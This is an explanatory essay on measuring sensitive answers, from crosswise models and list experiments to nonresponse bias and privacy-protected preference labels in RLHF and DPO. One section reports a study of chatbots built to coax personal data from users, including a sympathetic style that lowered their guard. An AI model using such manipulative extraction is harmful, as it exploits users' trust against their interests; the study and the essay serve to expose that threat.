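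The main evidence for the crosswise model is *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2021), a review of 45 studies. It compared crosswise and direct answers to 89 questions, and the crosswise model did worse on only five. The model's average advantage would raise a direct figure of 10% to about 21%. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, by Schnell and Thomas, analysed 141 questions and found an average difference of 4.88 percentage points, which was smaller in samples of the general population.

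Most of this evidence depends on the more-is-better assumption. Sagoe and colleagues also found that the advantage grew with sensitivity and disappeared when about half of people admitted the behaviour directly. But they measured sensitivity by how far the direct figure was from 50%, reasoning that unusual traits are more embarrassing. Random answers would produce the same pattern, since they pull every estimate towards 50% and change the estimates for the rarest traits most. The raters' scores in the earlier analysis of randomized response are more convincing because they did not depend on how many people admitted each behaviour.

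Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, tested whether people could deliberately distort their answers. They surveyed 1,946 university students about a sensitive road traffic behaviour and instructed some to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but left the estimates from the crosswise model unchanged. It therefore seems hard for people to flatter themselves under the crosswise model, but the estimates would also stay the same if people were answering at random.

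The strongest evidence against the crosswise model comes from asking about traits that almost nobody has. Höglinger and Diekmann asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported receiving an organ and two of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate for excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct one, which earlier researchers would have counted as a success.

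Höglinger and Diekmann found several possible causes but no complete explanation. Some people rushed through the instructions. Some of the harmless questions may not have had the expected share of "yes" answers. The lack of a "don't know" option may also have led some people to guess.

In one of Höglinger and Jann's dice games, players privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right, so they could cheat without being caught. The number of claimed wins implied that about 250 in every 1,000 players had cheated. Only about 25 of them admitted it when asked directly, compared with about 75 under the crosswise model. But the crosswise model also wrongly counted about 80 of the 750 honest players as cheats, so fewer than half of those it counted as cheats had cheated.

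In the other game, where the software recorded each roll, direct questions gave an accurate cheating rate of about 5%, and the crosswise model overstated it by about 8 percentage points. Forced response and the unrelated-question design produced few false confessions in either game, but neither got significantly more cheaters to confess than direct questions did. None of the indirect methods was more accurate overall than direct questions.

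Clearer instructions may help. Sagoe and colleagues report that the experiment in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* reduced false positives among highly educated people. In *Controlling social desirability bias*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) used an extended crosswise model that can detect some systematic errors. They found no such errors among 1,361 German students, and their estimate of hostility towards Muslims was higher than with a direct question. But they said they could not tell whether the higher estimate came from honesty or from careless answers.

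### How a list experiment works

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. Blair and colleagues illustrate it with Kramon's survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Interviewers read a list of things that might have happened during the campaign, then asked how many had happened to the respondent, but not which ones. One randomly assigned group heard four harmless items, such as seeing election posters nearby or discussing the campaign with a local chief. Another heard the same four plus a fifth about voting for a candidate because of a gift of money.

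The first group's average count was 1.73 and the second's was 1.96. Random assignment made the groups similar, so the difference of 0.23 should come from the fifth item, which means about 23% had voted for a candidate because of money. This was much higher than the figure from asking directly. A third group heard a fifth item about receiving money, whether or not it changed their vote. Their average of 1.93 implies that 20% had received money, close to the figure from asking about that directly.

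The number of people influenced by money cannot exceed the number who received it, so the estimate for influence (23%) is probably higher than the estimate for receipt (20%) by chance. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points.

A count usually hides the sensitive answer, but a count of zero or all five items reveals it. Researchers therefore mix common and rare items to make those counts unlikely. The method also assumes that people count the sensitive item truthfully and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. Blair and colleagues had enough data to test the second assumption in 166 experiments, and 160 passed the test.

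Careless answers can inflate list estimates too. People who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 will average 2, and those who pick from 0 to 5 will average 2.5. The difference of 0.5 gives an estimated rate of 50%, the same false result that random crosswise answers give.

How often this happens is unclear. Wolter and Diekmann found no significant false positives in five of six tests of the list experiment. But they cite a list experiment by Riambau and Ostwald that implied 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with Singapore's prime minister. In another study they cite, Kuhn and Vivyan checked voters' answers against official records in New Zealand and London. The list experiment did not make non-voters more honest, and it led more people who had voted to report that they hadn't. These errors brought the estimated turnout closer to the true figure, so the method appeared to work.

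### The cost in precision

List experiments are also much less precise than direct questions. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people and a true rate of 50%, a typical list estimate has a standard error of 4.09 percentage points, compared with 1.10 for a direct question. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so a list experiment would need about 14 times as many people, or 28,000, to match the direct question.

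Their formula shows where the loss comes from. The variance of the list estimate is

[π(1 − π) + 4*V* + 4*C*] / (*N* − 1)

Here π is the true rate, *N* is the number of people, *V* is the variance of the harmless count, and *C* is the covariance between that count and the sensitive answer. The three terms in the brackets are typically 0.25, 3 and 0.1, so nearly all the noise comes from differences in how many harmless items apply to people. Another problem is that half the sample never sees the sensitive item. If everyone instead answers two lists, with the sensitive item randomly added to one, the variance falls by about half.

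This loss of precision is worthwhile only if direct answers are biased enough. With 1,000 people, a list experiment is likely to be closer to the truth than direct questions only if the bias exceeds about 5.5 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is about 4 points. Even with 2,000 people, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if they differ by more than 20 points.

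### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments and compared the results with answers to direct questions on the same topics. The difference is an estimate of how far sensitivity distorts the direct answers. In the table, a plus sign means direct answers overstate the true rate, and a minus sign means they understate it.

| Topic | Average bias (points) | 95% interval | Experiments |
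|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |

They conclude that the bias is typically below 10 points and close to zero on some topics. It is largest when people are asked whether they support an authoritarian regime, since they might fear prison for giving the wrong answer. This fits their four-condition theory. The results on prejudice surprised them because they had expected people to hide racist opinions.

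The list estimates may be wrong, and false positives could make direct answers look more biased than they are. Many of the experiments were small, and in 98 of the 264, a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Blair and colleagues say that, in most cases, they can rule out only average biases as large as 10 or 15 points. The bias could be much larger in some places, and none of the topics in the table is close to a wish about medical treatment.

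Even a small bias matters to an assistant. Suppose 8% of users hold an unpopular preference and half of them deny it. A pollster's estimate would be only 4 percentage points too low, but an assistant that believed the denials would act against the wishes of half the people with that preference.

### What developers can use

Indirect questions are best suited to large anonymous studies of users. A developer might want to know how many people would refuse a ventilator but hide this from their families. A company with millions of users could recruit 28,000 people for a list experiment more easily than most academics could. But even a sample that large wouldn't correct for false confessions.

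In smaller studies, a direct question is often at least as accurate as an indirect one. Blair and colleagues point out that some simpler changes, such as letting people answer without an interviewer, can reduce bias without adding noise. An online form that doesn't ask users to sign in might therefore work better than a complicated list.

A developer who uses an indirect method could check it by asking a random group of users the same question directly, and by including in the indirect method an item that applies to almost nobody, such as having had Chagas disease. If the indirect method suggests that 8% of users have had Chagas disease, the developer should not trust it when it finds a similar increase over direct questioning in the share who would refuse a ventilator.

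In the end-of-life example, the assistant would still have to ask the user directly, whichever of these methods it used. If the user says that three of five statements about medical care apply to them, the assistant doesn't know whether refusing a ventilator is one of the three.

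## The trade-off between fewer refusals and truer answers

When a user doesn't answer a direct question, an assistant can leave the answer blank, or it can press for one by explaining why it matters, asking again, or removing the skip button. Pressing usually produces more answers. But the people who were reluctant to answer may also have the strongest reasons to lie, so some of the blanks will become false answers that the assistant can't recognise.

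Survey researchers have the same problem when they persuade reluctant people to take part. They distinguish between nonresponse bias, caused by people not taking part, and measurement bias, caused by participants giving untrue answers. To measure both, they need records on everyone they invited, including the people who refused.

### Paying non-voters to take part

In *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents*, Tourangeau, Groves and Redline (2010) invited 2,689 registered voters in Maryland to take a survey that included questions about voting. They already knew from official records who had voted in 2006. They gave some people $5 and others nothing, and described the survey in the invitation as about either politics or health. People answered by telephone or by mail.

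*How Errors Cumulate* (Tourangeau, 2018), a lecture on combined survey errors, reports that 43.7% of everyone invited to the survey had voted. Among the 904 who took part, 57.0% had voted, but 76.0% said they had. Non-voters were less likely to take part, which raised the estimate by 13.3 percentage points, and false claims of voting raised it by another 19.0. If no voter denied voting, about 44% of the non-voters who took part claimed to have voted.

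The payment changed the size of each error but not their total.

| | No payment | $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 23% | 44% |
| Had voted, everyone invited | 44.0% | 43.4% |
| Had voted, those who took part | 61.0% | 54.8% |
| Said they had voted | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Nonresponse bias (points) | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Measurement bias (points) | 15.0 | 21.1 |

The $5 payment almost doubled the response rate and attracted a more representative group, yet the final estimate moved by only a tenth of a point. Based on the percentages, the payment brought in about 145 more non-voters and about 77 more false claims. The share of non-voters who lied was about 38% without it and 47% with it. That difference could be due to chance, but measurement bias would have risen even if the share had stayed at 38%, because a larger share of respondents were non-voters, who had a reason to lie.

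Tourangeau and his co-authors expected the word "politics" to deter more non-voters from responding and to make those who did respond more likely to lie. Nonresponse bias was larger when they described the survey as political (15.9 points) than when they described it as about health (10.8 points), although the difference was only marginally significant. Measurement bias was almost the same, at 18.9 and 19.1 points respectively. Measurement bias was lower by mail than by telephone (17.1 points compared with 22.0), which is consistent with the earlier evidence on answering without an interviewer.

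### Losing people on the way to a more private method

A more private method can also lead fewer people to respond. Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau (2010), in *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, studied a survey that asked university graduates about their academic performance, and checked some of the answers against records. The survey first contacted graduates by telephone. Some then answered an interviewer's questions, while others had to switch to an automated telephone system or a website.

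The automated system and the website were meant to reduce false answers, but some graduates dropped out during the switch. For some questions, the bias from losing them cancelled out the benefit of greater privacy. False answers generally caused more error than missing graduates did on facts that graduates might want to hide, but less on neutral facts and achievements.

The data came from an experiment reported in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008), which randomly assigned graduates to the three survey methods. According to Tourangeau, graduates with academic problems were less likely to take part and more likely to misreport if they did. Nonresponse and misreporting therefore both made the graduates look more successful than they were.

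An assistant would create a similar switch if it sent users to a separate private form for sensitive questions, and some users would never open the form. Their missing answers could bias a developer's estimate of how many users would refuse a ventilator. If the user in the end-of-life example didn't open the form, part of their draft would be unfinished, but they could still complete it later.

### Are reluctant people less truthful in general?

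Stigma can make people reluctant to take a survey and more likely to answer falsely if they do. In *Measurement Error, Unit Nonresponse, and Self-Reports of Abortion Experiences*, Peytchev, Peytcheva and Groves found that women who were less likely to take part in a survey were also more likely to underreport abortions. They warn that simply raising the response rate could make estimates of abortion less accurate, though they found limited evidence that some changes in survey design can weaken the link. Yan cites a study by Preisendörfer and Wolter in which people who returned a mail survey late were more likely to hide a criminal conviction.

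The evidence is weaker where stigma is not involved. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) looks at people who give false answers to finish sooner. Many surveys ask questions such as "Have you bought clothes this month?" and follow every "yes" with more questions. Respondents soon learn that "no" is quicker. If the survey asks all the yes-or-no questions first, they can't learn this until they have answered them, so comparing the two arrangements shows how many people falsely answer "no" to avoid the follow-up questions.

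Bach and colleagues made this comparison in four sets of survey data from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany. They expected people who had been least likely to take part to use the shortcut most, but found only limited evidence of this. Earlier studies they review disagree. In Olson's study of a marriage survey, adding hard-to-recruit people slightly increased reporting errors, but the benefit of including them was greater. In a study by Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann, the extra errors outweighed the benefit.

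Tourangeau concludes that people with something embarrassing to report are less likely to take part and more likely to misreport, but that the evidence doesn't show that reluctant people are generally careless. In a telephone survey he describes, paying people $5 in advance significantly changed only two of 11 measures of effort. Those who got the money skipped fewer questions but spent less time on each one. So a user who ignores a question about document formatting is probably just uninterested, while one who ignores a question about ventilators is more likely to be someone who would also be tempted to lie.

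With an assistant, users may still learn to give whichever answer avoids follow-up questions. For example, if the assistant asks three more questions whenever a user would refuse a treatment but moves on whenever they would accept it, a tired user may start saying they would accept. The assistant could avoid this by asking about every treatment before it asks for details.

The share of users who answer is also a poor measure of success. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. It also describes two Pew Research Center surveys, one with a 25% response rate and the other with 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons.

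### An example with 1,000 users

An assistant should consider whose answers are wrong as well as how far the total is from the truth. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users hold a stigmatised preference, such as wanting to refuse a ventilator in a community that disapproves of refusal. The assistant asks this group in a way that makes skipping easy, and presses everyone in an otherwise identical group for an answer. The figures in the table are invented.

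| | Skipping is easy | Assistant presses |
|---|---|---|
| Holders who say so | 70 | 94 |
| Holders who deny it | 30 | 86 |
| Holders who skip | 100 | 20 |
| Other users who answer truthfully | 760 | 800 |
| Other users who skip | 40 | 0 |
| Observed rate among those who answer | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Nonresponse bias (points) | −8.4 | −1.6 |
| Measurement bias (points) | −3.5 | −8.8 |

Both estimates are far below the true rate of 20%, and the one from pressing is slightly closer. But pressing also raises the number of users the assistant would serve based on a false preference from 30 to 86. A researcher who relied on the more-is-better assumption would still prefer pressing because it produces more admissions.

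Pressing persuades 80 more holders to answer. If those who answered without pressure give the same answers as before, 24 of the 80 tell the truth and 56 lie. The group estimate can improve despite the lies because a skipped answer and a false one both leave a holder out of the count. Even if only 10 of the 80 had told the truth, the estimate would have been about as accurate as before. A developer who looked only at that estimate would see little sign of the harm to individual users.

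Whether pressing helps users overall depends on how bad a false answer is compared with a blank. Suppose each true answer is worth one unit more to the user than a blank, and each false answer is worth *c* units less. Pressing produces 64 more true answers, 24 from holders and 40 from other users, and 56 more false ones. It does more good than harm only if

64 > 56*c*, or *c* < 1.14

Among people with the stigmatised preference, the limit is 24/56, or about 0.43. They bear all the harm, while most of the benefit goes to people without the preference.

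The value of *c* depends on what happens when a question is left blank. If an assistant doesn't know whether a user wants news from a religious point of view, it can offer a mixture, so a false answer may do little more damage than a missing one. If a patient leaves a blank in an advance directive, a doctor may ask about it while the patient can still speak. If no one asks, the doctor and the relatives may choose a ventilator anyway. A false "keep me alive" could lead to the same treatment, but it would also give everyone a reason not to ask.

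### What a refusal reveals

Skipping a question is less harmful than lying only if other people don't treat the skip as an answer. In the example, 140 users skip when skipping is easy, and 100 of them hold the stigmatised preference. Anyone who knew these figures and saw that a user had skipped would therefore raise the probability that the user holds the preference from 20% to 71%. Blair and colleagues' third condition covers skips as well as answers.

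Pressing users to answer makes the problem worse for those who still refuse. All 20 users who skip under pressure hold the preference, so skipping the question reveals it completely. The pressure can also grow through what economists call unravelling. As people with nothing to hide answer to avoid suspicion, silence becomes more suspicious, which puts more pressure on everyone else to answer.

Real refusals may reveal much less. In the Maryland survey, 56% of the people invited had not voted. The published percentages imply that the figure was about 63% among those who didn't take part, so ignoring the survey was only weak evidence of not having voted. People ignore surveys for many reasons, such as being busy. Skipping one question during a conversation has fewer innocent explanations, so it may reveal more.

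Relatives don't have these statistics, but they know the user. If they see a medical document in which the user answered every question except the one about ventilators, they may guess why. They may be wrong, since some people leave the question blank because they haven't decided, but the user may still have to explain.

### Offering "prefer not to say"

An option such as "prefer not to say" lets people refuse by choosing one of the listed answers. None of the studies above compared the same question with and without this option, so the evidence for offering it is less direct. Some students in Guven and colleagues' study used a skip button when an AI interviewed them, and Höglinger and Diekmann suspected that the lack of a "don't know" option led some people to guess.

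The option to skip protects people only if users with nothing to hide also choose it. For a skip to reveal nothing in the 1,000-user example, half of the other 800 users would have to skip too. That would leave 500 blanks, and developers would learn less about the group. Randomized response loses information in a similar way.

Developers can make refusal less conspicuous without losing so many answers. They can put the same skip option on every question, so that it doesn't mark any one question as shameful. "Skip for now" would probably reveal less than "prefer not to say", which suggests that the user is withholding an answer.

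The assistant may need to know whether a user has declined, hasn't decided or hasn't reached the question, because it should respond differently in each case. It shouldn't ask again after a clear refusal, but it could offer an undecided user more information. In an end-of-life document, a blank could mean any of the three, so a doctor or family member reading it would not know whether the user had thought about ventilators.

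### When one question affects later answers

A sensitive question can also harm responses to the questions that follow it. Baum, Dietrich and colleagues tested this in *Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census* (2022), after the Trump administration proposed a citizenship question for the 2020 census. They gave 9,035 people an online questionnaire modelled on the census form. A random half also had to say whether each member of their household was a US citizen.

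People who got the citizenship question skipped more of the later questions. The increase was largest among those with the most to fear.

| Respondents | Later questions skipped, without citizenship question | With it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9% | 30.0% | +3.2 |
| Hispanic | 34.4% | 38.8% | +4.5 |
| Hispanic, born in Mexico or Central America | 9.0% | 19.2% | +10.2 |
| Hispanic, born in Puerto Rico or Cuba | 12.1% | 13.0% | +0.9 |
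| Not Hispanic | 19.0% | 20.9% | +2.0 |

The effect on people born in Puerto Rico or Cuba, most of whom are US citizens, was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that fear of the consequences, rather than annoyance at an extra question, caused much of the increase among people born in Mexico or Central America.

Respondents who got the citizenship question also identified fewer members of their household as Hispanic (31.0%, compared with 35.0%). Baum and colleagues counted a missing answer the same way as a different ethnicity, so the increase in skipping, rather than false answers, could account for much of the drop. Among people born in Mexico or Central America, skipping rose by 10.2 points and reports of Hispanic household members fell by 8.3, so skipping alone might explain the whole change.

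Baum and colleagues estimate that the question would have reduced the number of Hispanic people reported in the census by about 6.1 million, or 12% of the Hispanic population in 2010. This is a large extrapolation from an online panel, and it is higher than the estimate from the Census Bureau's own randomised trial. The real census also follows up with households that leave answers out. Still, the experiment shows that a sensitive question can worsen the answers to other questions.

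Survey researchers can limit this problem by asking the sensitive question last. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro did this in their Mississippi abortion survey because people were less willing to answer other political questions after being asked directly how they voted. An assistant can leave the question about ventilators until the end of a planning session, but the user may come back the next day to ask about a will or a family visit. If the ventilator question made them wary, they may say less about those subjects too, and without a comparison group the assistant can't tell what they held back.

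### A trial of chatbots that seek personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much personal information people would disclose to a chatbot designed to extract it. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four styles of conversation. One style was an ordinary assistant, and the other three sought personal information. Of those three, the first asked for it bluntly, the second was meant to help with the user's request before asking, and the third was reciprocal, offering emotional support and relatable stories.

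Participants could talk about anything. They knew only that Zhan and colleagues were interested in their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, they learned the study's full purpose and could withdraw their data. The researchers used software to count the pieces of personal information in each conversation, and then asked participants whether any of it had been false or incomplete.

The blunt and help-first chatbots collected the most information, with no significant difference between them. The sympathetic chatbots collected less, but still significantly more than the ordinary ones. Participants were more likely to report giving false or incomplete information to the blunt and help-first chatbots than to the other two kinds. They reported similarly little faking with the sympathetic and ordinary chatbots.

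Zhan and colleagues checked some of these reports against details participants had already given the recruitment company. Of 41 people who said they had given false information and whose answers could be compared, 40 had done so. Sixteen of those 40 had used a blunt chatbot, 17 a help-first one, four a sympathetic one and three an ordinary one. Of 20 people who said their information was true, 17 had given matching details.

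The check covered only basic facts such as age, gender and country, so it can't show whether people told the truth about their health or income. Ordinary chatbots also rarely asked for personal details, which gave people fewer chances to fake them. Most of what people disclosed was not very sensitive, with age, hobbies and country the most common details.

Some participants gave true but vague answers. One gave an age range of 21 to 25, another said only that they were from Europe, and a third mentioned "a small city" without naming it. Others openly used an invented name, including one who called it "fictitious for safety reasons". These replies are safer to use than a secret lie because the assistant can tell that something is missing. A rough age may be enough for career advice, and asking for the exact age could lead the user to give a false one.

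Zhan and colleagues later gave 50 more people a form instead of a conversation. The form offered a more personalised chatbot in return for details such as age, income and religion, and said that every answer was optional. Only 12 people (24%) disclosed anything. In the comparison groups, 97.5% of people disclosed something to a help-first chatbot and 93% to a sympathetic one. Both chatbots ran on the largest of the three models, which obtained more information than the smaller ones.

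The comparison exaggerates how much the conversation itself contributed, because it uses the two most productive of the 12 chatbots and a form that asked for everything before people had received any help. People weren't always honest on the form either. Four of the 12 who disclosed something gave false details, including all three who completed every field. With such small numbers, that may be a coincidence, but a complete set of answers can be less reliable than one with gaps.

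### Why success at extraction is no licence to use it

The sympathetic chatbots did well at avoiding both refusals and false answers. But Zhan and colleagues built them to demonstrate a threat, and this result would worry anyone who cared about the participants' interests.

People trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones, although the sympathetic ones were designed to collect personal data. As with the casual website in the experiment on bad behaviour, a pleasant manner made people less cautious without making disclosure safer. Participants protected themselves from the more obvious chatbots by giving false names and vague answers, so a method that reduces faking by hiding people's reason to fake leaves them more exposed.

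Many questions also had little to do with what people wanted. One participant, who was unsure about changing jobs, was asked for their name and age. They had expected questions about their skills and eventually had to repeat their original request. A true answer about their age would have made the data more accurate, but it would not have improved the advice.

A better test of a persuasive style is whether people would still answer if they knew who would receive the information and why. An assistant drafting an end-of-life document can explain both when it asks about ventilators. It can also ask kindly, since the subject is difficult and the answer serves the user's own purpose. If it used the same kindness to collect details of the user's income or their mother's medical history for a company's records, many users would probably object once they found out.

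Some users will still decline after an honest explanation. The assistant can then finish the rest of the document, leave the ventilator section blank and tell the user how to complete it privately.

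## How preference-learning systems handle missing and false answers

If one user leaves the ventilator question blank, the gap affects only that user's document. But developers also train assistants on many people's choices between pairs of replies. If people are embarrassed to choose the reply they prefer, it will seem less popular than it is, and every later user will get an assistant trained on that mistake.

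### How choices become scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use thousands of raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a numerical score, and then adjust the assistant to produce replies that score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant on the choices without a separate reward model.

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of replies A and B,

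P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training estimates the scores from raters' choices. If 60% of raters choose A, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

### Three ways to lose a preference

Suppose a user asks how to tell their religious family that they don't want a ventilator. Reply A explains how to refuse one, and reply B urges the user to accept whatever the doctors offer. Of 1,000 potential raters, 600 privately prefer A, but many of those 600 feel that choosing it is disrespectful. The figures in the table are invented.

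| What the 600 do | Choose A | Choose B | A's share | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answer truthfully | 600 | 400 | 60% | +0.41 |
| Half skip the comparison | 300 | 400 | 43% | −0.29 |
| A quarter choose the respectable reply | 450 | 550 | 45% | −0.20 |
| Half never join the panel | 300 | 400 | 43% | −0.29 |

In each of the last three cases, the reward model learns that B is better. Only the skipped comparisons leave a gap that a developer could notice.

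The next stage of training can exaggerate the error. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of RLHF in which the ideal assistant multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β sets how strongly scores count. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 5, an assistant trained on truthful labels would give reply A 88% of the time. If a quarter of A's supporters choose B instead, A's share of the labels drops by only 15 points, but the assistant would give reply A just 27% of the time.

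The recruitment of raters can exclude people with unpopular views before labeling begins. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting raters was how well they agreed with its own researchers. This may screen out careless workers, but it can also screen out people who disagree for good reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and warns that a narrow or opaque choice of raters can amplify bias in models trained on the data.

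When the raters are ordinary users, they also choose the prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a user's hidden aims can influence both the questions they ask and the feedback they give. A user who fears discovery may never ask about refusing treatment, so most of the feedback on that subject would come from people with less to hide.

Missing labels can also affect which labels a developer collects next. In active learning, a model selects the examples for people to label in each round. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (2023) explains that missing labels in one round change the model and therefore which examples it selects later. The paper concerns machine learning in general, but a reward model trained this way could have the same problem.

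### Why more labels don't fix it

As in a survey, collecting more answers in the same way doesn't remove the bias. If half of A's supporters skip the comparison, A's estimated lead will stay close to −0.29 even with ten times as many raters, although the true lead is +0.41. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about labels that shift with the rater's state. Even a small shift, from 50% to 53%, can give one style of reply a steady advantage if it recurs across many similar prompts.

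Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that unreliable ratings can be biased in one direction. In a dataset about harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to people who had no real opinion or made one up on the spot, which is different from hiding a real one.

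Preference-learning systems mainly test raters by checking whether they rate the same or similar material the same way twice. This wouldn't detect concealment, because a rater who picks the respectable reply every time would look very reliable. Filtering out inconsistent raters could even give that person more influence, while removing someone who chose honestly once and cautiously another time.

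Even with truthful labels, a reward model can fail to serve some users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explains that an ordinary reward model learns the average opinion of its raters. If 60% want reply A and 40% want reply B, giving everyone the same reply disappoints at least 40%, while a model that accounted for each person's preference could satisfy them all. But building such a model requires linking the labels that came from the same person, even if that person isn't identified, and a linked series of choices reveals more than any one of them.

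Pooling raters' answers can also give them a reason to lie other than embarrassment. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that standard methods combine the preferences of people whose circumstances differ in unrecorded ways using a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks options by how often they would beat the alternatives. A rater can therefore help a favourite by marking down its strongest rival. As a remedy, they propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. This can reveal disagreement among raters, but only if it shows up in their labels.

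### Random errors and concentrated errors

The damage from false labels depends on who gives them. In the example, a quarter of A's 600 supporters choose B, so 15% of all labels are wrong and A's share falls to 45%. If 15% of labels were wrong at random, some of B's supporters would also choose A by mistake, so A would still have 57%. Random errors pull the result towards 50%, but they don't change the winner unless more than half the labels are wrong.

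A developer who knew that 15% of labels were wrong might assume that the errors were random and correct for them. The usual formula subtracts the error rate from A's share and divides by one minus twice the error rate. When the errors are random, this turns 57% back into the true 60%, but when they are concentrated, it turns 45% into about 43%, which is even further from the true share.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a similar difference in simulations. It treats preferences as a direction in a space of reply features and measures error as the angle between the true direction and the learned one, so zero is a perfect match. The average error was 0.38 when labels flipped at random and 0.59 when flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, it was about 0.15 in both cases. A standard correction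 for the overall error rate made the size of the scores more accurate but didn't improve the direction in either case.

One proposed method gives each label a weight and reduces it when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. In a test on a language model, as the share of randomly flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the new method's stayed between 53% and 55%. But at most half of the labels it marked as suspicious had actually been flipped.

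This kind of method could be harmful when most people hide a preference. The few honest labels would contradict the model, so they would lose weight. Luo and colleagues can guarantee their results only if the first round of training points in roughly the right direction, and they note that errors tied to particular features can prevent that. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate error rate for each comparison and reversing the label's influence when the rate is above one half. But if 70% of raters choose B, the labels alone can't show whether they prefer it or are hiding a preference for A.

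Replacing embarrassed human raters with AI may not solve the problem of false answers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that language models used to classify text also tend towards socially approved answers. Some were too lenient and others overcorrected, so they could push a study's conclusions in opposite directions. Choosing between replies is a different task, but developers who use AI raters would need to check for the same problem.

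### Flipping labels on purpose

Randomized response reveals too little about any one user to guide a medical document, but it suits training reward models, which requires only the pattern across many people's answers.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out how to do this for comparisons. After the rater chooses, their device flips the label with probability

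*g* = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

and sends only the result. This gives each label local differential privacy at level ε. At ε = 1, *g* is about 0.27. If 60% of raters truly choose A, the developer will see about 54.6%, and can recover the 60% with the same correction that Warner used for the spinner.

Real training involves thousands of different comparisons, so developers apply the correction to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let *L*(A) be the ordinary loss for a label that favours A, and *L*(B) the loss for one that favours B. When the developer receives a label for A, the corrected loss is

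[(1 − *g*) × *L*(A) − *g* × *L*(B)] / (1 − 2*g*)

At ε = 1, the correction multiplies the loss for the received label by about 1.58 and the loss for the opposite label by about −0.58, then adds the two. Averaged over the random flips, this sum equals the loss for the rater's original choice. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) developed this correction in *Provably Robust DPO* for DPO with any known flip rate below one half.

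As with the spinner, the correction magnifies random error. In the simplest case, where raters are evenly split on one comparison, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2*g*)² times as many labels for the same precision, or about 4.7 times as many at ε = 1. Wu and colleagues derive the same factor for reward models, so 1,000 private labels at ε = 1 are about as informative as 214 ordinary ones. They also prove that, under strong privacy, no method can do fundamentally better as the number of labels grows.

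### Experiments with private labels

Wu and colleagues tested the approach on a language model with about a billion parameters, using 38,821 real comparisons of helpful replies. The model's win rate was 53.8% before it learned from any comparisons.

| Epsilon | Chance of a flip | Labels needed for equal precision | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 400 times as many | 53.0% |
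| 0.5 | 38% | 17 times as many | 55.4% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 times as many | 60.7% |

At ε = 0.1, the 38,821 labels are worth only about 97 ordinary ones by this measure, which would explain why training didn't help. Ordinary DPO without privacy reached 70.4%. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the methods, since Wu and colleagues' approach is also designed to underestimate uncertain scores.

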